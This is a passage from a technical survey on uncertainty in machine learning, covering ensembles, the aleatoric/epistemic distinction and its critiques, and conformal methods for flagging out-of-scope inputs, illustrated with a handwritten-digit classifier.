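A deep ensemble is a set of networks, typically five, that developers train separately from different random starting weights. The training error has many separate minima as a function of the weights, and each run tends to end in a different one, so the members can reach qualitatively different solutions that all fit the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, though their advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. An ensemble needs several times the computation and storage of a single network.

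Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty with only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step. If developers leave it on after training and run the same image through the network repeatedly, each pass uses a slightly different version of the network, and the spread of the answers is the estimate. These versions all stay close to one solution, so the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

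The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures how fast the training error rises as the weights move away from their final values. It then fits a normal distribution over the weights, which is narrow where the error rises steeply and wide where many values fit the data almost equally well. Developers often apply the method only to the last layer, which takes little compute but ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract.

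Some ensembles save compute by sharing most of their weights among members, but this can make the members too similar to be useful. Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent work which found that the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, computed nearly identical functions and detected out-of-scope inputs poorly.

### The step from disagreement to out of scope

These methods all measure disagreement between models, not whether an input resembles the training data. Using disagreement to detect out-of-scope inputs assumes that models which agree on familiar inputs will disagree on unfamiliar ones. The entropy formula does not imply this assumption about how the models extrapolate.

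The literature often treats it as natural that epistemic uncertainty is higher where training data is sparse. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) cites results that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of training data around an input, and infers that a threshold on this uncertainty will find inputs with little training data nearby. Malinin and Gales more cautiously describe the relationship as a design goal. Bayesian methods aim for a set of models that agree near the training data and increasingly disagree away from it, but this is hard to guarantee for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

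Some models do behave this way. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) gives the example of a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. With this kernel, the influence of each training example fades with distance, so the data narrow the range of plausible functions only nearby, and uncertainty stays high elsewhere. The paper concludes that Bayesian inference does not produce this behaviour in general.

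A classifier that separates 4s from 9s with one straight line shows how the premise can fail. Enough training digits will fix the line's position, and a straight line that is known in one region is known everywhere. The plausible models then agree almost completely about the letter y, even though it is as far out of scope as before.

Modern networks often fail in a different way. Many consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The raw scores of such a network are made of flat pieces joined at creases. Along any straight path away from the data, the network eventually crosses its last crease, and from then on the gap between the scores for 4 and 9 changes at a constant rate. At distance t it equals a + bt for some constants a and b, so

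p(4) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

A gap of 4.6 is enough for a probability of 0.99. Unless b is exactly zero, the network's confidence approaches 1 as the input moves farther away. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such distant inputs almost always produce high confidence.

For two such networks, the epistemic estimate far from the data depends on the signs of their slopes b. Opposite signs lead to the second row of the table, and equal signs lead to the third. Equal signs are a real risk because the members share an architecture and a training set. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example in which networks learned a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre. An ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42 at distances outside the training range, but its members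 barely disagreed because they all continued in a straight line in the same direction. A second ensemble, with the correct rotational symmetry built in, remained accurate at unseen angles, with an error of about 0.05. At unseen distances, however, its error was 4.88 and its disagreement was no more reliable.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that infinitely many data sources fit the same training range within any fixed tolerance and then diverge without limit outside it. A learner that kept all of them would be highly uncertain about every unfamiliar input. A practical learner keeps only those that its features and architecture favour, so agreement among its members may reflect their shared design rather than the data.

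Results on real images are also mixed. In an example from Valdenegro-Toro, a digit classifier with Monte Carlo dropout makes very low-entropy predictions for some pictures of clothing and high-entropy predictions for some actual digits. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning, accordingly recommends treating ensemble disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not as a complete anomaly score.

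### Giving unfamiliarity its own term

Malinin and Gales responded by separating out a third type, distributional uncertainty, which arises when the test data come from a different source than the training data. The other two are data uncertainty, their name for the aleatoric kind, and model uncertainty, which concerns the parameters. They call data uncertainty a "known-unknown", because the model can recognise a hard case of a familiar kind, and distributional uncertainty an "unknown-unknown".

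Their Prior Network measures the third kind with a single network. It outputs a Dirichlet distribution over softmax vectors rather than a single softmax vector. The distribution has one positive parameter per label, α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the network's raw score for label k. Dividing each α_k by their sum α_0 gives the average softmax vector, which is the ordinary softmax output. The sum α_0 determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average.

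Raw scores of 6 and 6 give two Dirichlet parameters of about 403 each, which correctly puts almost all the probability close to (0.5, 0.5) for the smudge. Raw scores of 0 and 0 give two parameters of 1, which makes every vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1) equally probable, as it should be for the letter. With these distributions, the entropy formula gives a mutual information of about 0.001 bits for the smudge and 0.28 bits for the letter.

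Ordinary training does not determine α_0, so Malinin and Gales trained the network to produce a sharp distribution on in-scope examples and a flat one on out-of-scope examples. Their method detected out-of-scope images better than earlier methods in tests on digits and small photographs. But it requires out-of-scope examples for training, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that its success depends on how well those examples represent the inputs the model later receives.

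Posterior networks don't need the extra examples because they estimate the density of the training data in the network's internal features. Mukhoti and colleagues also use feature density to measure epistemic uncertainty, and they use softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. These methods directly measure how familiar an input is, so they don't depend on ensemble members disagreeing, but they do depend on the features keeping letters and digits apart.

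Other methods replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set. A larger set means greater epistemic uncertainty. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. If these bounds are correct, the list {A, B} contains the true label with a probability of at least 0.9. A single distribution could not support that guarantee, because the user would not know how far it might be from the true one.

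Developers often build a credal set from the predictions of an ensemble and every mixture of them. The two members in the third row of the table then produce a set with one element, (0.99, 0.01), so the epistemic uncertainty is again zero. The guarantee for {A, B} also requires the set to contain the true distribution over the labels, but a letter y has no true distribution over the ten digits.

### Reading the split from conformal prediction

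Conformal prediction does not distinguish between sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, calls it in a sense orthogonal to most other methods, since the user sets the confidence level in advance and the method adjusts the prediction to match. Several researchers have nevertheless tried to use it to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

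Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, show why this is difficult for the common version that uses held-back calibration examples. They consider numerical predictions. The outcome is f(x) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is noise, and the model's error at x is δ(x) = f(x) − f̂(x), where f̂ is its prediction. The usual strangeness score is the absolute difference between outcome and prediction:

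R = |ε + δ(x)|

A score of 5 may come from noise of 5 around a perfect prediction, or from a model error of 5 with no noise. For 90% coverage, the method finds a threshold that 90% of the calibration scores fall within and adds that margin on both sides of every prediction. Because the threshold is computed from all the scores together, it doesn't indicate whether noise or model error dominates at a particular input.

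If the noise and the model error are the same everywhere, one margin is correct for every input. If only the noise varies, dividing each score by an estimate of the local noise makes the interval wider where outcomes vary more. If the model error varies too, the score also needs a separate estimate of that error, such as the spread of an ensemble. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) instead fits a Bayesian model to the scores. In its illustration, the new intervals widen where there are no training data, while standard intervals stay narrow, and both keep their overall coverage.

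The widening again depends on how the added model extrapolates. In *CREDO*, Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026) build intervals whose width divides into a noise part, an epistemic part and a calibration margin. They warn that a Bayesian posterior can extrapolate confidently, so they offer a version that explicitly measures how scarce the training data are around each input. Where data are scarce, this version discards fewer extreme models, which widens the interval.

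A result from October 2026 connects the two traditions more directly. It starts from the original form of conformal prediction, which retrains the model on the new input with each possible label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, study how far each of these trial labels, or pseudo-labels, pulls the model towards itself. They define the formability Φ_c as the probability of label c after retraining on the input with that label, minus its probability before. If w_c is the average probability of c under the posterior before the addition, their lemma states that

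Var[p(c | x)] = w_c Φ_c

The variance is taken over the plausible models, so it measures their disagreement about c. The proof takes three steps.

1. By Bayes's theorem, adding the pseudo-label c multiplies the weight of each model by p(c | x) / w_c, where p(c | x) is the probability that the model gives to c.
2. The new average probability of c is therefore the old average of p(c | x)², divided by w_c.
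3. Subtracting w_c gives Φ_c = (average of p(c | x)² − w_c²) / w_c, and the numerator is the variance.

In the second row of the table, the average probability of a 4 is 0.5. Adding the pseudo-label 4 eliminates the member that was certain of a 9, and the probability rises to 1, so the formability is 0.5. The variance is 0.25. In the first and third rows, both members give the pseudo-label the same probability, so their weights don't change and the formability is zero. The exact version therefore misses the same out-of-scope inputs as mutual information does.

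In practice Zargarbashi and colleagues retrain one network for each label instead of reweighting a fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, retraining moves the model into a different valley of the training error, where the pseudo-label is more probable. The Laplace approximation can't find such alternatives because it describes only one valley.

They tested the idea on artificial data with three classes, each a round cluster of points in a plane. The new input was in the middle, equally far from all three centres, so its true label was always close to a three-way guess. They then moved the clusters together until all three overlapped completely. The input stayed ambiguous, but more and more labelled points surrounded it. Softmax entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.82 and 0.92. The formability variance, summed over the labels, fell from 0.276 to 0.061, a factor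 of 4.5.

In a second run, the clusters stayed fixed while the input moved from the middle, through the centre of one cluster, and far out the other side.

| Position of the input | Softmax entropy | Formability variance |
|---|---|---|
| Between the three clusters | 0.92 | 0.166 |
| Centre of one cluster | 0.32 | 0.024 |
| Far beyond the cluster | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Entropy is high at both ends of the path, but the formability variance is more than twice as high at the far end as at the other. The variance therefore separates out-of-scope inputs from ambiguous ones, as expected under the epistemic view. However, the classifier used RBF features, whose influence fades with distance. Far from the data, its raw scores settled near a constant that every pseudo-label could shift. The premise about extrapolation therefore holds for this model, but the experiment does not show that a ReLU network would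 behave the same way.

A related experiment suggests that typicality can fail to tell an isolated input from an ambiguous one. When the input was far from every calibration point, retraining made the model fit whatever label it received, raising that label's probability by 0.3 to 0.4. All three labels entered the 90% prediction set, so each had a p-value above about 10%. The isolated input therefore had acceptable typicality and low separation, which is the pattern of an ambiguous input.

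On real data, Zargarbashi and colleagues mostly tested whether each measure could rank a model's wrong answers above its right ones. Formability was close to the best methods on images and on graphs, such as networks of scientific papers. On multiple-choice questions for language models, plain softmax entropy did better. Retraining a language model for every answer would have taken too much compute, so they approximated it with a single small update, which may have weakened the result. Heavy computation is a problem for the method in general, as it was for the original conformal procedure.

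The results for detecting shifted or unfamiliar images were mixed and depended on the kind of shift. An older measure called regret, which also retrains on every label, did better at this task, while formability did better at finding errors on familiar data. Regret is the logarithm of one plus the sum of the Φ_c, without the weights w_c. The weights may explain the difference. Suppose a network gives a letter the probabilities (0.99, 0.01), and retraining on the second label raises that label's probability by 0.7. This increase counts as only 0.007 in the weighted variance, but as the full 0.7 in the sum used for regret.

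## The view that no single two-way division fits every purpose

Formability and regret do well at different tasks, and so do other measures. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that the best method varied across the tasks researchers use to test epistemic estimates. Some researchers conclude that "epistemic" and "aleatoric" do not name two well-defined quantities, and that users should start from the task instead.

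### Two words for seven quantities

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two words have too many meanings. In one influential line of work they find four quantities behind "aleatoric":

- the entropy that would remain in the model's prediction after unlimited data
- the entropy of the process that generates the training data
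- the entropy of the process that generates the test data
- the average entropy of the individual members' predictions, as in the entropy formula

They find that "epistemic" refers to three more quantities: the drop in the prediction's entropy after unlimited data, the entropy of the model's parameters, and the mutual information between parameters and label. These can differ widely. A network's weights can be uncertain even when its prediction for every digit is certain, because many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Mutual information is only the current model's estimate of how much unlimited data would lower the prediction's entropy, and it can be far off when the model has seen few examples.

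Their replacement defines uncertainty through a decision that someone must make without knowing some fact. A loss function measures how bad each action would be for each possible fact, and the uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action achieves under the model's beliefs. If the loss is the squared error of a guess, the uncertainty is the variance. If it is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, the uncertainty is the entropy. With Chow's penalties of 1 for a wrong digit and 0.2 for a rejection, the smudge has an uncertainty of 0.2, because rejecting it is the best action. A digit that the model reads with probability 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.01.

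From this starting point, Bickford Smith and colleagues define separate quantities for the jobs that the two words used to share.

| Quantity | Meaning | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive uncertainty | expected loss of the best action under the model's own beliefs | a loss function |
| Expected uncertainty reduction | average drop in that uncertainty after a given number of new examples | also a learning method and a way of collecting data |
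| Reducible and irreducible parts | the drop after unlimited new examples, and what remains | the same |
| Predictive performance | average loss on real outcomes | a trusted source of outcomes |
| Data dispersion | the uncertainty in those outcomes themselves | the same |

None of these measures whether an input is out of scope. Predictive performance comes closest, since it compares the model with reality, but it requires correct labels, and no digit label is correct for the letter y. Allowing the model to decline doesn't solve the problem either. If the model classifies the y as a 4 with probability 0.99, its uncertainty is 0.01, so it will answer. For it to decline because the input is out of scope, the list of possible facts would have to include "not a digit", and someone would have to assign that a probability.

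Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, also derive uncertainty measures from a loss function, but add a term for the gap between model and reality. They draw labels from the model's own predictions and ask how surprising those labels would be under the true probabilities p*. With logarithmic loss, the average over the M members of an ensemble is

average surprise = D(p̄ ‖ p*) + I(Y; W) + (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

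Mutual information and average entropy are the familiar epistemic and aleatoric parts. The new term D, called grounding, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the average prediction from the truth, and it is zero only if the two are equal. Suppose both members are 99% sure that a shape is a 4, but people use it equally often for a 4 and a 9. The mutual information is then zero and the average entropy is 0.08 bits, but grounding is 0.92 bits. Grounding would therefore expose a mistake that the members share, but computing it requires the true probabilities, which are usually unknown for a digit and don't exist for a letter.

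### Definitions that contradict each other

Even the term "epistemic" has conflicting definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) collect several in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a survey on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by the number of models that still fit the data, others by how much those models disagree, others by the scarcity of training data near the input, and others as what remains after subtracting aleatoric uncertainty from the total.

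The main example is a model that must estimate θ, the probability that a certain shape is a 9 rather than a 4. Suppose only two values, θ = 0 and θ = 1, still fit the data, and both are equally plausible. The two values predict opposite labels with certainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible with two labels. But the data have ruled out every other value of θ, so the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero if it is measured by the number of remaining models.

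The conflict is also about which of two situations is worse.

| Belief about θ | Mutual information | Number of plausible models |
|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1 | 1 bit | two |
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible | 0.28 bits | unlimited |

Ranking inputs by disagreement would put the top row first, while counting models would put the bottom row first. The density definition can't be applied until someone checks how many training images resemble the shape.

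If epistemic uncertainty is defined as whatever is not aleatoric, the definition depends on what counts as aleatoric. Researchers disagree, for example, about a model that draws a straight boundary where a curve is needed, because more examples will not remove its errors. Those who define aleatoric uncertainty as what the best model of the chosen type cannot remove call this uncertainty aleatoric. Others reserve that word for variation in the label itself, so they call it epistemic. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that standard methods ignore this kind of bias, and so overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty.

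Alamri and colleagues trained models on artificial data with a curved boundary and known probabilities. A model limited to straight boundaries stayed more uncertain than those probabilities justified, even with more examples. Neural networks with only one or two hidden units had the same problem after training on 20,000 examples. The excess uncertainty looked like noise in the data, but it disappeared in wider networks.

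In the same experiments, a flexible network trained on few examples was overconfident, and its predictions became less certain and more accurate as the training set grew. Alamri and colleagues therefore think that asking whether uncertainty is reducible is incomplete unless one also names the resource that would reduce it, which could be data, a larger model or more computation.

### The two-region theorem

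The word "data" can mean different things. Researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data, and they usually measure it with mutual information. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition and this measure are incompatible.

The proof uses inputs from two regions. A sorting office, for example, might train its digit reader only on domestic mail and then receive a foreign envelope. On foreign mail, a certain shape always means 1 or always means 7, but the office doesn't know which. In Young's version, a hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All training inputs come from region 0, where each label is a fair coin flip independent of J. The model has to predict a label in region 1, where the label equals J.

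1. The training data have the same distribution whatever J is, so they carry no information about it. However many there are, J remains a fair guess, and the mutual information between J and the new label stays at 1 bit.
2. Anyone who knew J would know the new label for certain, so the aleatoric part is zero.
3. A single labelled example from region 1 reveals J and removes all the uncertainty.

All of this uncertainty counts as epistemic under the measure, but it doesn't meet the definition of epistemic uncertainty because no amount of training data reduces it. It would then have to be aleatoric, but the measured aleatoric part is zero.

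The coin flips simplify the proof, but the argument requires only a hidden fact that affects labels only where there are no training data. The labels don't have to be perfectly reliable either. If labels in region 1 match J only 90% of the time, the epistemic part is 0.53 bits, and training data from region 0 still don't reduce it. Ten labelled examples from region 1 would bring it below 0.01 bits.

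In practice, the domestic mail might include a few foreign envelopes. The epistemic part then eventually shrinks, but the number of examples required is inversely proportional to the foreign share. If one training example in 10,000 comes from region 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the 0.53 bits remains after 7,800 examples.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. An unfamiliar input can easily have the last kind. The sorting office cannot tell from a high epistemic estimate alone whether to label more domestic mail or look for foreign mail, and in this example labelling domestic mail wastes money.

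One foreign example is enough for the foreign shape because its correct label is already on the list. For the letter y, developers must both collect data from elsewhere and add a label. Young's categories concern uncertainty among the listed labels, so they don't cover an input for which every listed label is wrong.

Young also shows that an ensemble may not reveal the problem. If developers train networks on many simulated versions of the task, half with each value of J, the best prediction in region 1 is even odds. Every member learns to predict this, so their disagreement disappears. In the 90% version, the epistemic estimate of an eight-member ensemble fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53. A smudge also makes the members agree on even odds, so a user would mistake the foreign digit for an ambiguous one.

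Young finds a different problem with typical deep ensembles, which train on one fixed data set. In a linear model with more weights than training examples, the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined. Each member keeps its random starting values for these combinations, so their disagreement depends on how widely the developers spread the starting weights. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance of the predictions. This is less serious for detecting out-of-scope inputs, because changing the spread multiplies the variance for every input by the same factor. The ranking of inputs in this model is therefore still correct, although the size of the estimate is arbitrary.

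Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) draw a more direct conclusion about unfamiliar inputs in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both concern the label once the input is given, so neither covers whether the input belongs to the domain. They add a third kind, domain uncertainty, which they base on the probability of the input itself given the training data D, and combine it with the prediction:

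p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

They also acknowledge that estimating the probability of an image is hard, and that models built for the purpose sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. They note too that the product doesn't show why a value is low, since a familiar smudge and an unfamiliar image with one clear reading can get the same value. A user who wants to distinguish them has to look at the two factors separately.

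### Replies in defence of the division

Defenders can answer that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were always relative to a model and its data. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), the terms are unambiguous within a given model, and uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another. Adding a second measurement to each example, for instance, can separate two overlapping classes, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty. But it also spreads the same examples over a larger space with more gaps, which raises epistemic uncertainty. For the smudge, the extra measurement could be the town name on the line above. A model given only the digit can do no better than even odds, but with the town name as well, it could learn from more data which postcodes belong to which towns.

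Sale and colleagues argue similarly in a 2026 paper that Alamri and colleagues quote, attributing the alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Young's theorem is compatible with this reply. *JUCAL* defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of those probabilities. By that definition, the sorting office's uncertainty is plainly epistemic. No contradiction follows, because the definition does not imply that more training data will reduce this uncertainty.

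Young expects this answer and objects that practice still relies on the promise. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more data from the usual source. Researchers validate new estimators by showing that their values fall as the training set grows, and at least one widely used estimator has that fall built into its formula. The objection is sound, but it applies to how people use the division, which they could fix by stating which data they can collect. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that reducibility depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

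A more practical defence is that an imperfect split can still improve decisions. Bickford Smith and colleagues give an example from active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people label next. In the cases they studied, mutual information was worse than plain entropy at estimating how far the model's uncertainty would eventually fall, yet choosing examples by mutual information produced more accurate models. They suggest that mutual information better tracks what the model will learn about its parameters from the next few labels, which matters more when the labelling budget is small.

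In a position paper of the same year, *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof and colleagues accept some of this. They agree that the terms remain useful in training and active learning if authors define them and state the task. For deciding when to abstain, they point to a method by Mukhoti and colleagues. In that method, either feature density or softmax entropy can block an answer, whether or not the two checks are called epistemic and aleatoric.

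### Whether the objection reaches typicality and separation

Typicality and separation can also serve as a pair of checks. They avoid Young's contradiction because neither number is defined by what more data would do, and the two need not add up to a total. Like the product of Aldomà and colleagues, a label p-value concerns the input and label together, but it requires only a ranking of examples by strangeness, not a probability for every possible image.

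The drawback is that the two numbers do not show whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. Low separation can come from a smudge or from a small training set, so a team deciding whether to pay for more labels would need other evidence.

Typicality and separation also depend on the choice of strangeness score, as the two-region example shows. Suppose there are 999 training examples, all in region 0, and the score is the distance to the nearest other example. The new input is then the strangest under either label, so typicality is 0.001 and separation is 0.999, which correctly marks it as unfamiliar. Now suppose the score is based only on the probability a model gives to the label, and the model gives both labels equal probability everywhere. Every example then gets the same score, so typicality is 1 and separation is 0, as they would be for a perfectly familiar, ambiguous input.

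Typicality and separation also may not show that an input is both atypical and ambiguous. For example, a foreign digit in an unfamiliar style might be either a 1 or a 7. If both labels have a p-value of 0.004 and the other eight have 0.001, typicality is 0.004 and separation is 0.996, almost the same as for the letter y. The full list of p-values does rank 1 and 7 highest, but with 999 training images their lead amounts to three images. Dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts can in principle represent this case better, because both parts can be high for the same input.

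Losing the short list matters little if the system passes every atypical image to a person, who will just need slightly more time. It matters more to a team that wants to extend the system. The team would have to add a new label for a letter but not for a foreign 1 or 7, and typicality and separation are nearly the same for both.

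## What randomness theory guarantees about an out-of-scope report

If a system reports an input as out of scope whenever its typicality is at or below a threshold ε, the probability that it will wrongly report an in-scope input is provably at most ε.

1. Typicality is the largest label p-value, so it is at least as large as the p-value of the true label.
2. If typicality is ε or less, the true label's p-value is therefore ε or less as well, and for an in-scope input this happens with probability at most ε.

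The second line is the validity condition for a randomness test. It holds for any strangeness score and any number of examples, as long as the examples are exchangeable. With a threshold of 1%, a digit reader will on average report at most one real digit in 100 as out of scope.

The actual rate can be lower, because a report requires all ten labels to fail. A badly smudged 4 may look strange as a 4 but ordinary as a 9, in which case the system won't report it. With a very accurate classifier, most misses are empty prediction sets, so the rate is close to ε.

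### No promise of power

The bound guarantees nothing about letters. Suppose a system gives each example a random strangeness score that doesn't depend on the image or the label. It will report 1% of digits, as the bound allows, and also 1% of letters.

*Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025) distinguishes the validity of a predictor from its efficiency. A predictor is valid if the p-value of the true label is rarely small, and it is more efficient the smaller the p-values of the false labels are. The IID assumption guarantees validity, but efficiency depends on the strangeness score. All ten labels are false for a letter, so detecting the letter depends entirely on efficiency.

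A calibrated measure of epistemic uncertainty can have the same guarantee. A developer could use an ensemble's disagreement as the strangeness score, rank each new image among held-back digits, and report the image if its p-value is 1% or less. The false-alarm rate would again be at most 1%. The bound is therefore no reason to prefer typicality, and the choice has to depend on which method detects more letters.

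### What the average hides

The probability in the bound is over both the past examples and the new input, but a sorting office usually uses one calibration set for months. Suppose the set has 999 digits, scores never tie, and the true label of a real digit always has the largest p-value. With a threshold of 1%, the system reports an image if its score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score. The share of real digits above that score varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990. Its mean is 1%, and it lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With only 99 calibration digits, that range is from almost zero to 3.7%.

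The bound also applies to the average over inputs. If 5% of writers use an old-fashioned hand and all the false alarms fall on their digits, the system can report 20% of those digits as out of scope and still keep the overall false alarm rate to 1%.

A low value can also mean that the past data are at fault, because the ideal version of typicality applies to the whole completed sequence. If someone had entered every training image twice in a row, every completed sequence would be atypical, even if the new image were an ordinary 4. The practical p-value doesn't depend on the order of the training examples, so it would miss this fault. But it will also make ordinary digits look strange if the calibration digits came from a cleaner scanner than the one now in use.

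Faulty data can also let letters go undetected. Suppose 20 of the 999 past images are letters that annotators labelled as digits by mistake, and these are about as strange as a new letter and stranger than any real digit. The new letter is then equally likely to have any rank among the 21 letters, so its p-value ranges from 0.001 to 0.021. A 1% threshold would catch it in 10 cases out of 21.

### The smallest possible p-value

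Because the count includes the new example, no label p-value can be below 1/(n + 1) with n past examples, or 1/(m + 1) with m calibration examples. The 500 calibration examples that Angelopoulos and Bates suggest give a minimum of about 0.2%. A system with that many examples and a threshold of 0.1% would never report an input as out of scope, however unusual it was.

Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, calls this the fundamental limitation of conformal prediction and shows how to go slightly below it. Conformal prediction uses only exchangeability, while Vovk's alternative makes fuller use of the IID assumption. In the simplest form of this alternative, the strangeness score is 0 for an ordinary example and 1 for a strange one. Suppose all 19 calibration examples are ordinary and the new one is strange. Under exchangeability, the strange example was equally likely to be in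 any of the 20 positions, so the p-value is 1/20, or 5%.

An IID source that produces strange examples with probability p gives this pattern with probability p(1 − p)¹⁹, which is at most 1.89%, at p = 1/20. The two answers differ because an exchangeable source can guarantee exactly one strange example in every 20, like a bag with one black ball and 19 white ones. With an IID source, the probability of exactly one is at most about 38%.

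| Strange examples among 19 calibration examples | Conformal p-value | p-value using the IID assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.89% |
| 1 | 10% | 4.35% |
| 2 | 15% | 7.18% |

For large calibration sets, the minimum falls by a factor of e, about 2.72. Vovk proves that some method of this kind improves on every non-trivial conformal predictor that uses a calibration set. But the better methods are harder to compute and rarely achieve the full factor, so he does not recommend replacing conformal prediction with them.

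A smoothed conformal predictor also avoids the minimum. If the new example is the strangest of all, its smoothed p-value is 1/(m + 1) times a random number between 0 and 1. With 19 calibration examples and a threshold of 1%, the system would report such an input one time in five. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%, but whether the system reports the strangest input depends on a random draw. Vovk notes that practitioners often avoid randomisation for reasons like this.

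### When out-of-scope inputs are rare

Most reports can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is small. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images are letters and the rest are digits. With a threshold of 1%, the system will wrongly report up to about 100 of the digits. If it wrongly reports 100 and catches every letter, only 10 of the 110 reports, or about 9%, are right. If it catches half the letters, the share is below 5%. If 1,000 of the images were letters and the system caught them all, about 92% of reports would be right at the same threshold.

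A lower threshold helps only if there are enough calibration digits. At 0.1%, there would be about 10 false alarms and half the reports could be right, but this requires at least 999 calibration digits. For 90% of reports to be right, the threshold would have to be about 0.011%, which requires about 9,000. The letters would also have to remain stranger than almost all of those digits, and a larger collection of real handwriting is likely to contain more very untidy digits.

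### Many inputs and one calibration set

When a system tests thousands of images against the same calibration digits, its errors are not independent. If the calibration set contains unusually few strange digits, every new image will look stranger than it should, so one false alarm makes the next more likely.

With 19 calibration digits and a threshold of 5%, the system reports an image if it is stranger than all 19. Two new digits both cause false alarms if they are the two strangest of all 21, which has a probability of 1 in 210, or about 0.48%, compared with 0.25% if the tests were independent. After one false alarm, the probability of another is 9.5% instead of 5%.

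The effect is smaller for large calibration sets, but it accumulates over many inputs. With 999 calibration digits and a threshold of 1%, two simultaneous false alarms are only about 10% more likely than if the tests were independent. Yet the number of false alarms among 9,990 digits will usually be between about 45 and 175, compared with about 80 to 120 for independent tests.

Statisticians who run many tests often control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reports that are wrong. The standard method for keeping this rate at or below a chosen level q is the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. It sorts the p-values of N inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/N, and reports the first k inputs. The rule remains valid when p-values tend to rise and fall together, as they do when they share a calibration set. Sun, Sun and Zhao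 (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, credit Bates and colleagues, among others, with using conformal p-values in this way to guarantee error rates for any sample size. These guarantees require the calibration and test examples to be jointly exchangeable.

The rule accounts for how rare the letters are, but it needs very small p-values. For 10,000 images and a q of 10%, it can report 10 images only if their p-values are 0.0001 or less. With 999 calibration digits, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the rule can report images with that value only if there are at least 100 of them. About 10 digits and at most 10 letters will have it, so the system will usually report nothing. With 9,999 calibration digits, all 10 letters could have a p-value of 0.0001, along with about one digit. The rule would then report all 11 images, 10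 of them correctly.

Sun and colleagues developed a correction for out-of-scope inputs that arrive in clusters, such as a bag of misdirected forms reaching the sorting office. Their method pairs every new image with a "mirror" image known to be in scope.

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each new image and for its mirror.
2. Divide both by a weight, which is larger where out-of-scope inputs seem more common, for instance at a certain time of day.
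3. For a given cut-off, count the pairs in which the new image has the smaller value, and the pairs in which the mirror does. Only values at or below the cut-off count.
4. Add one to the number of mirror wins and divide by the number of new-image wins. This estimates the false discovery rate at that cut-off.

A real digit is as likely to beat its mirror as to lose to it, so the number of mirror wins estimates how many of the new-image wins are false alarms. Each in-scope image needs to be exchangeable only with its own mirror, so the weights can differ between pairs. The method needs one extra known digit for each image tested. Because the estimate adds one to the number of mirror wins, the method reports either no images or at least 10 at a false discovery rate of 10%. Sun and colleagues stress that the power of any such test depends critically on the classifier that supplies the scores.

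### The universality theorem

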